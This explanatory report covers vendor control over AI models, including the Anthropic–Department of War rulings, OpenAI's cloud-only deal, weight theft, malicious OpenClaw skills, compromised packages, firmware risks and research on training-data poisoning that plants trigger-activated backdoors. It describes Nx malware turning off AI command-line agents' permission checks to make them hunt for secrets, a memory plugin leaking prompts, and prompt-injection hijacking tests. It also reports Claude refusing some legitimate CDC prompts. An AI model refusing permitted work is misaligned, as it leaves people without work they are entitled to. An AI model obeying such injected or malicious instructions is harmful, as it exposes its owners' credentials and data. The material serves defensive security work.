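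An owner who runs the harness can respond by changing models. Traefik Labs, which sells gateways for this purpose, describes how a company can send all its prompts to one internal address and decide there which model receives them. The company can then replace a hosted model with a local one by changing a setting, without changing the programs that use it. OraCore's *Fable 5 ban exposed a model-routing race* reports that four open models answered requests during a short gap in access to Fable 5. An agent may do worse on the new model, particularly if its owner tuned its instructions to the old one. Traefik Labs also warns about the filters that many companies put around a model, for instance to remove personal details from prompts. If those filters also run on a vendor's servers, every request still depends on the vendor after the switch.

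## A vendor's closed model inside the customer's walls

A customer that wants to use a leading closed model without sending its prompts to the vendor can ask for a copy to run on its own isolated network. The vendor still owns the weights and sets the terms of use, but the customer no longer needs the vendor's permission for each answer. Google sells Gemini this way to air-gapped sites, and OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

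Vendors rarely publish what they can still do to a model after they deliver it. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Two federal courts ruled on the dispute, and both had to consider how much control Anthropic had over a model on the military's own systems.

### From contract to blacklist

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a largely undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms allowed these users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans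 and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March. The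 Department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, which let them keep using it in the meantime even though a Department official had called the company hostile.

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

### What Anthropic could do to a model it had delivered

The Department's technical case came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He warned that the model might also contain hidden biases or back doors, and could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that Michael cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights".

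Anthropic replied with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, who explained that Anthropic hands the model to the Department or to a main contractor and has no further part in the deployment. The delivered weights do not change. Anthropic cannot log in, alter the model, shut it down or read the Department's prompts. It also cannot patch the model as a software company patches a program, and has to train a replacement instead. Before anyone uses the replacement, the Department and the cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of other models and of people.

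Unlike the commercial version of Claude, Claude Gov has only a limited monitor. It gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The two prohibitions were therefore only contractual promises, and Anthropic would have had no log showing whether the Department had broken them.

In one episode of the dispute, Anthropic could learn what Claude had done only by asking someone. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to that use.

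Michael also said that Anthropic's negotiators had expected the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. A military commander could reasonably object to that arrangement. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contract, so the arrangement would have limited the Department only as far as the Department chose to comply.

In the ruling of 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access" to a deployed model. The evidence came from Anthropic's own executives, and the court did not send an expert to inspect the systems. It is still fairly strong evidence, because the Department had custody of the installation and every reason to contradict Anthropic. The Department was also auditing the company's technology for malicious intrusions and offered no evidence of any.

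The government also changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Michael's second declaration, a week later, covered only the danger from new versions. In the final briefs, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

Anthropic kept one kind of influence over the delivered copy, because the behavior it had trained into the model, including refusals, came with the weights. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Running the model on an isolated network would not have prevented those refusals. A customer with a closed model can reword its requests, but it usually has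 no right to retrain the model, so it may have to wait for the vendor to supply a different one.

### Two laws, two rulings

The law before Judge Lin, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns the danger that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that the law refers to covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier a saboteur. The Department tested each new version of Claude and decided when to install it. Many other suppliers of defence software could also hide something in an update, so the danger was not unique to Anthropic.

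Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The ruling left the Department free to stop buying Claude.

The second case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because only that court can review designations under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict.

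On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. He wrote that the definition depends on what Anthropic does, regardless of its motives.

Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The designation could therefore stand even if Anthropic could not access the copy already in use.

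The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces its argument, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, and the Department had kept working with it and awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. The Department acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

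Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and Henderson concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

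The rulings conflict on retaliation, but their readings of the two laws can both be right. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Anthropic won under one law, but the Department could still exclude Claude under the other.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought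 the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The running copy and its successors

The two rulings are easier to reconcile if one separates control of the running copy from control of its successors. On the evidence in the California case, only the Department and its contractors could read the running copy's prompts, change its settings or switch it off. Anthropic still decided what the next version would be able to do and what it would refuse, and the Department could not change that by isolating its network.

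The Department had real power because it could decline to install a new version. Lin gave this considerable weight, reasoning that worries about future models could not justify an emergency when the Department decided whether and when to install them. But a customer's only choices are to keep the old model, take whatever the vendor offers next, or change vendors.

How much this matters depends on the work. A model that sorts maintenance records may be good enough for years, but one used to defend a network against attackers with newer models may be out of date within months. In April 2026, a few weeks after the government tried to expel Anthropic, the company announced its Mythos model and offered it for cyber defence. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, while the White House discussed further collaboration with Anthropic. Lin took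 this as evidence that the government did not fear sabotage. It also supports the D.C. Circuit's point about old models, because the agencies apparently did not want to do without the new one.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer's employer, the America First Policy Institute, is a conservative think-tank, and Thayer had also filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The concern is still reasonable, and it applies even if the vendor isn't malicious. A vendor that believes its models should not select targets could train the next one to refuse, and could announce the change and give its reasons. The Department would then have a worse model for a job that the Department considered lawful.

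The Department's tests would probably catch an open refusal of that kind, because testers try each new version on the tasks the Department wants it for. The tests would be less likely to catch a fault that someone had trained the model to show only in response to a rare cue. The government's lawyers warned about this kind of fault when they spoke of "poisoned" models, but they offered no evidence that the existing tests would miss one or that Anthropic had ever planned one.

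The larger difficulty with the majority's argument is that it applies to every vendor of closed models, because they all train the successors to the models they sell. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If the Department replaces Claude with another closed model, it will depend on another company's training.

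The Department is still entitled to choose a vendor that has accepted its terms. Accepting the terms makes a dispute less likely, but it does not let the customer see what the next set of weights will do. Competition probably gives the customer more protection. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors. A customer that has already tested a second model can refuse a bad new version of the first without being stuck with the old version. It can also negotiate the right to keep running its present copy while it switches. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department with such a transition.

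### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic, and published its account the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract allows the Department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to allow. OpenAI nevertheless says its technology will not direct autonomous weapons, carry out mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions about people.

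OpenAI intends to enforce these limits by keeping control of the running copy. The model stays in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" of classifiers and other protections that OpenAI runs and can update. OpenAI does not put the model on edge devices (computers in the field, such as one inside a drone). OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI criticises other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. That description fits Claude Gov, whose usage policy Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

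The Department thus let OpenAI keep something close to the power it had accused Anthropic of having. OpenAI can replace a classifier while the military is using the model, and the new one might block a request that the old one allowed. The D.C. Circuit's reading disregards motive, and under that reading such a change looks more like manipulating a product to deny its function than anything Anthropic could do to a delivered copy. The difference is that the Department agreed to OpenAI having this power, and OpenAI had accepted the contract term that mattered most to the Department.

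Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo published by the technology news site The Information. He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Department's business. But there are good reasons to doubt that cloud-only deployment can do all that OpenAI expects of it.

OpenAI says that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on an edge device. This is true of a weapon that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but a drone with a working link could send images to a data centre and receive instructions back. A model in the cloud could also choose targets hours before a mission and pass the list to simpler software on the weapon. Keeping the model off edge devices therefore rules out only some autonomous weapons, and OpenAI has to rely on its classifiers, staff and contract to prevent the others.

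Classifiers can have trouble telling such uses apart. A request to find vehicles in a set of photographs may look the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or to a missile. OpenAI would need to know what happens to the answer after it leaves the model, and the Department controls that part of the system. The cleared staff might be able to find out, but OpenAI does not explain how much of an operation they can see or whether they can stop it.

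The contract also has a gap. Under its terms, the model will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", but the Department writes its own policy, and a later Secretary could require less human control. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The wording OpenAI has published gives a date for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, January 2023, but none for "Department policy". The two sides could therefore disagree about which version of the policy applies.

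OpenAI's arrangement gives it a better remedy than Anthropic had if the Department breaks the terms. OpenAI says it could end the contract. It could probably also stop the service, because it runs part of the system. Anthropic could have ended its contract, but the delivered copy of Claude would have kept working.

### The risk of stolen weights

The weights of a hosted model stay in data centres that the vendor or its cloud partners run. Outsiders receive only the model's answers, so the operators affiliated with Alibaba had to collect millions of them from Claude. Someone who copied the weights from a customer's server would have the model itself, and could run it without an account and retrain it to remove its refusals. The lack of a remote switch, which protects the customer from the vendor, would also prevent the vendor from disabling the stolen copy.

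Air-gapping a network makes it much harder to steal weights remotely, but does less against someone who can enter the building. Vendors do not publish the size of their leading models, but even a model with ten trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on a single ten-terabyte hard drive. Every new site also adds administrators and maintenance staff who can get near the disks. If one of them took a copy, the vendor would have to rely on the customer to notice and report it.

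Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and probably guards its machines at least as well as a commercial data centre does. Security will vary more among the companies to which Amazon and Anthropic now offer on-premises models. A model on a drone or vehicle would be even harder to protect, since an enemy could capture the machine and the weights stored on it. OpenAI presents its refusal to use edge devices as a safeguard against autonomous weapons, but it also protects its model weights.

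A vendor can reduce the risk by supplying the hardware itself, as Google does for air-gapped Gemini, or by using chips that keep the weights encrypted so that even the customer's administrators can't read them. It can also keep its newest model in its own data centres and deliver an older one, but that would leave the customer further behind the hosted models.

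## Software and model weights that come from strangers

An owner who replaces a vendor's model with an open-weight one on their own machine relies on many suppliers instead of one. The agent still needs weights, a program to run them and a great deal of free software, most of it written by people the owner has never heard of. Physical custody does little to prevent a supply-chain attack, because the attacker's code arrives in a component, update or extension that the owner chose to install.

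### What the owner installs

Leaving aside the operating system and the firmware beneath it, a local agent such as OpenClaw needs the components in this table.

| Component | Who can alter it | How the owner might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, anyone who uploads a retrained or compressed copy, and the download site | A checksum (a short fingerprint of a file) exposes a swapped file, but not behaviour planted in training |
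| Inference server, the program that runs the model | Its maintainers, or someone who steals their login | The release does not match the public source code |
| Libraries that the other programs use | Many separate maintainers, or someone who steals their logins | Usually through a public warning |
| Harness | The project's maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | Unexpected network traffic, or a reading of the code |
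| Extensions | Anyone with an account on the registry | Reading the instructions before installing |
| Updates to any of these | Whoever controls the publisher's account that day | Other people's reports, if the owner waits for them |

Libraries are the hardest to track. They come from package registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. One package can require many others, which the installer fetches automatically, so an owner may be running a library without knowing it.

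### Malicious extensions

OpenClaw's extensions, called skills, are text files of instructions for the agent, sometimes with scripts attached. Most owners get them from ClawHub, a public registry. In early 2026, publishing a skill there required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). OpenClaw's developers admitted that they could not review submissions in time, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026).

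The security company Koi audited all 2,857 extensions then in the ClawHub registry. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious ClawedBot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from what looked like a single campaign. By 16 February, Koi had found 824, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700 extensions, so the malicious share fell from 12 per cent to about 8.

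Most of these extensions promised something ordinary, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos. Their instructions told the user to first install a helper program, which stole passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency and the keys for logging in to other computers. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found this kind of fake prerequisite in 607 of 703 malicious extensions collected from ClawHub. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes an extension that no antivirus engine flagged, because it contained almost no code and the malware arrived only when someone followed the instructions.

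A few attackers used other methods. Koi found two extensions that searched a betting market as advertised, but also opened a back door whenever the agent ran a search. Another, disguised as a weather tool, sent the agent's configuration file, including any passwords in it, to an outside address. An owner could use any of these extensions for weeks without noticing anything wrong.

Other counts vary widely. *ClawdPwned*, an audit from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, found 49 likely malicious extensions among 2,556, or about 2 per cent. The sample was nearly as large as Koi's first one, so the growth of the registry can't explain the gap. Without the one big campaign, Koi would have found only six malicious extensions, so a sample taken before that campaign, or after ClawHub removed it, would contain far fewer. The definitions also differ. Koi looked for malware, whereas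 *ClawdPwned* judged extensions against the OWASP LLM Top 10, a general list of security risks in software built on language models.

Some of the published percentages also assume different registry sizes. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an estimate by Bitdefender that about 17 per cent of the extensions it analysed in the first weeks were malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a figure from Cisco of over 800 malicious extensions, "roughly 20% of the registry". That implies a registry of about 4,000 extensions, less than half the size Koi gives for a nearly identical count of malicious ones. *SKILLLITE* also describes a much stricter study that collected 98,380 extensions from public registries and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or about one in 630.

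The chance that an owner's next extension is malicious depends on which extensions people install, so none of these percentages measures it. Attackers inflated the download counts and ratings of their extensions to make them appear above the genuine products.

ClawHub now displays verdicts from three automated scanners. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared these verdicts on 61,990 extensions and found that they differed on 23,702. Two security specialists then reviewed 180 extensions without seeing the verdicts. Each scanner caught between 22 and 61 per cent of what the specialists flagged. Among extensions that no scanner had flagged, the specialists would have flagged about a quarter. They flagged anything that deserved a closer look, so these were not all malware. The 180 also came from a pool of only 276 extensions whose files the researchers could match exactly. Still,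 a clean result is weak evidence that an extension is safe. Reviews by other users rarely help, because 78 per cent of the listings had neither a star nor a comment.

### Compromised packages

An owner can avoid unfamiliar extensions, but this doesn't protect against a compromised package that the owner already uses and trusts. Attackers take over a maintainer's account or the project's release process and publish a malicious update under the package's real name.

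On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software projects. They stayed online for just over five hours, according to *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), and they collected passwords and keys and posted them publicly on GitHub. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. The attacker then used stolen GitHub logins to publish more than 6,700 private code repositories from at least 480 accounts. Wiz warned over 50 large organisations, most of which had not known they were affected.

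The Nx malware also tried to use its victims' own AI agents. It looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, turned off their permission checks and asked them to list files worth stealing. About half the victims had at least one of these agents. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and other attempts failed because of faulty settings. Overall, the agents helped steal data in fewer than a quarter of cases. An owner running a local model could not count on similar refusals, especially if they had chosen a model trained not to refuse.

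On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets a program call models from many vendors, to the package registry PyPI. They got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. The first warning reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were live for only about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and gives a detailed timeline. Nobody has published a count of victims, which would be lower than the number of downloads because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

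The attack was discovered partly by luck. FutureSearch, an AI research company, was the first to report it to PyPI. The package had arrived on one of the company's machines as a dependency of a plugin for Cursor, an AI coding tool. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed, which led an engineer to investigate. Without the bug, the malware could have kept stealing credentials for much longer.

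On 23 September 2026, attackers targeted agent software directly. Over about three and a half hours, they published malicious versions of MemOS, which gives agents a long-term memory. 林 (2026), in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, reports that one affected package was a plugin for OpenClaw. Each time the agent consulted its memory, the plugin passed the user's current prompt to the malware. An owner could have kept the model, the harness and the log at home and still exposed their prompts to a stranger. The malware contained code for spreading to other packages, but nobody had yet seen it do so.

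Large companies' packages are vulnerable too. On 17 November, Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026) identified two malicious versions of Microsoft's software for building agents. They ran whenever Python started and stole credentials for cloud services and for the systems that build and release software. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports that both versions are no longer on PyPI.

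### Tampered and poisoned weights

A weights file can infect a computer before the model produces any output. Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain code that the computer runs when it opens the file. The safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only the numbers and a description of them. Some files for local use include a chat template, the text that the inference server wraps around each conversation. Someone who edits the template can add hidden instructions to the model without changing the weights.

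Behaviour planted in training is much harder to find. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment with models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, even though the largest had trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest. If that pattern holds, an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents however much data the developer collects. But the planted behaviour was harmless, and the experiment doesn't show whether so few documents could teach a much larger model something complicated, such as sending passwords to a stranger.

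Vendors of hosted models also train on web pages that strangers write, so they face the same risk. Owners who download weights face another, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model and upload it as, say, a faster version. That person controls all the new training data and doesn't have to hide anything from a developer.

Owners have one advantage, because they can examine the weights. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner extracts fragments of these examples from the model and tests whether any of them work as a trigger. It works best on triggers that produce a fixed response, and would be more likely to miss one that only made the model write slightly less secure code. A hosted customer cannot run such a scan and has to rely on the vendor.

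A model can also be unsafe even if no one has tampered with it. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Some of the tests tried to hijack agents with planted instructions, a technique called prompt injection. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

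The agency belongs to a government that wants American AI to prevail, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. The tests found weak resistance to attack, which is not evidence that DeepSeek planted anything. They also provide little evidence about other Chinese models, including the Qwen models NVIDIA recommends for local agents. But an owner who picks a model for its size and benchmark scores may never test whether it can be hijacked, and if it turns out to be vulnerable, no vendor will replace it overnight.

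### How well the defences work

The simplest defence is to pin versions, which means installing only an exact version whose checksum the owner has recorded. LiteLLM's official container image used pinned versions and was not affected by the attack. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the newest version.

Owners have to update eventually, so PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version less than, for example, three days old. The malicious versions of Nx, LiteLLM and MemOS were all discovered within hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. However, a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the owner makes exceptions for them. It also works only if somebody else finds the malware during the wait, and in LiteLLM's case that happened only because of a bug.

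Pinning offers less protection with OpenClaw extensions. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) traced the version histories of 21,420 extensions and found that most of the risky ones were risky from their first release, so an owner who pins one of those keeps a risky version. A few extensions began clean and became risky later, typically within about an hour.

Digital signatures can show who published a package and which system built it. They might have exposed the LiteLLM attack, because the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI and skipped the project's usual release process. Signatures failed in May 2026, when attackers compromised 84 releases of TanStack, a widely used set of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for recording how software was built, the attackers submitted a proposed change to TanStack,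 and TanStack's automated checks ran their code. The code tampered with a store of files that the release process later reused. This let the attackers steal TanStack's temporary publishing credential and use it to sign their own packages.

The malicious packages had valid signatures that correctly named TanStack's repository and release process. SLSA's stricter standard would have blocked this route of attack by isolating each build from the others, but npm's built-in signing does not require isolation. The build runs that published the malware also failed, so an alert on packages from failed builds could have caught it within minutes.

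The credentials behind signatures also have weaknesses. PyPI advises maintainers to replace long-lived passwords with "trusted publishing", which gives the build system a short-lived credential. In October 2026, Adebayo reported a flaw in npm's version of this system (*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

With reproducible builds, independent parties compile the same source code and check that they get an identical package. This would probably have exposed the TanStack malware, which was in the stored files but not in the source, and the LiteLLM malware, which had no matching public release. It would not have helped with MemOS, because the attackers used a maintainer's account to add their code to the public source, so an honest rebuild would have included it. The method is hardly practical for model weights, because few developers publish all their training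 data and retraining a large model would cost far more than most owners could pay.

A component list, often called a software bill of materials, records every package and version in a program. After an attack, an owner with a good list can find the affected machines in minutes and knows which passwords to change, but the list does not prevent attacks by itself. It also will not include any program that an extension instructs the agent to download while it works.

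All of these measures can fail, so the owner also needs to limit what malware could reach. VirusTotal recommends running OpenClaw in a sandbox and keeping it away from sensitive credentials. This can be inconvenient because people often install an agent so that it can use their email and accounts.

### What a hosted vendor takes over

A hosted vendor chooses the packages, pins and scans them, and replaces any credentials that are stolen. Customers of LiteLLM's own cloud service, for example, did not have to do anything in March. A vendor can afford a security team to do this, but an individual owner usually does it in their spare time or not at all.

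Vendors use many of the same packages, though. The TanStack attack reached two OpenAI employees' computers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, and the company found no evidence that they reached customer data or altered its products. After an earlier attack through Axios, another JavaScript library, OpenAI had begun to require a minimum package age and to check where packages came from, but the two computers had not yet received the new settings. The Axios attack also had victims elsewhere, and SecurityWeek reports that the security company Huntress found evidence of compromise on 135 machines.

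This account of the breach comes from OpenAI itself, although the company hired an outside forensics firm to investigate. Its customers could not have checked, because they have no list of the packages on OpenAI's computers, whereas owners who host their own systems can at least inspect their own. But a successful attack on a vendor's production systems could reach all its customers at once, while an attack on one owner's machine may affect only that machine.

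The breach also affected software on customers' own computers. The repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so OpenAI replaced them and told Mac users to update by 12 June. After that date, macOS would block new downloads and launches of apps signed with the old certificate. Even someone who owns a Mac with the Codex harness installed can therefore find that an old version no longer starts because OpenAI has withdrawn its signature.

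## Firmware beneath the operating system

Server and chip makers use signatures to control which code a machine will run, much as OpenAI does for its Mac apps. Much of that code is firmware, software stored in a device's chips that runs before and beneath the operating system. A server's owner can replace its disk and choose every program on the disk, but usually cannot read or rewrite the firmware that starts the server.

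### From power-on to agent

Suppose a small company runs an open-weight model and an agent on its own Linux server, which has NVIDIA accelerators (the chips that do the model's arithmetic). Plugging in the server starts its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that lets administrators run the server remotely. Pressing the power button starts the boot firmware, which prepares the processor, memory and disks, then starts the boot loader, a short program that loads the operating system. If the Secure Boot setting is on, the boot firmware runs only a boot loader with a trusted signature. The operating system loads the graphics driver, and the driver loads firmware into the accelerators. The inference server can load the weights and the harness can send its first prompt only after these steps.

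| Layer | Who writes it | Who signs it | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | AMI, the server maker or the open-source OpenBMC project | Usually the server maker | Change settings and install the maker's updates, seldom read or replace the code |
| Boot firmware | The server maker and its suppliers, mostly starting from shared open-source code | The server maker | Read the shared part and change settings, seldom replace the code |
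| Boot loader | Open-source projects | Microsoft, a Linux distributor or the owner | Read and replace it |
| Operating system | Open-source projects and a Linux distributor | The distributor or the owner | Read and replace it |
| Graphics driver | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, the distributor or the owner | Read and change the part inside the operating system's core, but not the closed remainder |
| Accelerator firmware | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Choose among NVIDIA's versions |

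The accelerator gives its owner the least control over its firmware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre accelerator, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. NVIDIA ships much of the H100's firmware with the driver, so a driver update can change it. A security processor on the chip runs this firmware only if NVIDIA has signed it. Because the firmware is closed, the researchers had to infer what it did from the traffic between the driver and the chip, and from NVIDIA's patents.

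The signature also protects the owner, since malware that takes over the server cannot install its own accelerator firmware. Publishing a layer's source code is of limited help, because someone with a single server is not going to read millions of lines. Matrosov and Pagani (2026), in *Broken Trust*, counted 8.9 million lines of C code in a management controller's software, compared with 6.5 million in a standard Linux kernel.

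### A computer that stays on

The management controller has its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts, and it runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server is off. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) says that one login gives access to the server's keyboard, screen and mouse, its power switch and its firmware updates, and lets the user start the server from a disk image stored elsewhere.

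Someone with that login has many of the powers of physical custody without entering the building. They can switch the agent off, or boot the server into another operating system and copy the session history and model weights from an unencrypted disk. In 2019, researchers showed that on some HPE and Dell servers an attacker could also read the running server's memory through the controller without the operating system detecting it.

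NVIDIA's security team tested AMI's management controller firmware, which many server makers use, and found 18 flaws. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, the team used the controller to get a command line on the server without the server's password, and found a way to turn off Secure Boot. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 GPUs, also relies on a management controller.

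On many servers, a program with full administrator rights can in turn send commands to the controller over an internal connection that requires no password. An agent that runs with those rights, or malware that hijacks the agent, could therefore create its own account on the controller. Malware that also changes the controller's firmware survives when the operating system is reinstalled or the disk is replaced. In 2021, researchers found such malware, called iLOBleed, in the controllers of HPE servers, where it could wipe the servers' disks. When administrators tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed faked the update and remained in place.

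The owner can still stop the controller by unplugging the machine, and no firmware can prevent that. But unplugging the machine doesn't show whether it is safe to turn back on.

### The AMI and Supermicro flaws

In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in AMI's MegaRAC controller software. An attacker can alter a web request to make it appear to come from the server itself, and the controller then skips the login. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* rates the flaw 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale if the controller is open to the internet, and 9.6 if an attacker has to be on a neighbouring network.

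Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in devices from HPE, ASUS and ASRockRack, and expected it to affect more than a dozen makers. The HPE device, the Cray XD670, is a server for AI work. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-10756 · Ami · Ami Spx* (2025) also lists several ASUS workstation boards, which an enthusiast might buy to run a large model at home. AMI released a patch, but each maker had to build it into its own update, and each owner then had to take the server down to install it.

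CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, citing evidence of active attacks. Federal agencies had until 16 July to act, according to NIST's National Vulnerability Database. The flaw was the first in a management controller to be listed, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium sells firmware security and has an interest in making the problem sound large. CISA's listing is better evidence that attackers were using the flaw, though it does not show how often.

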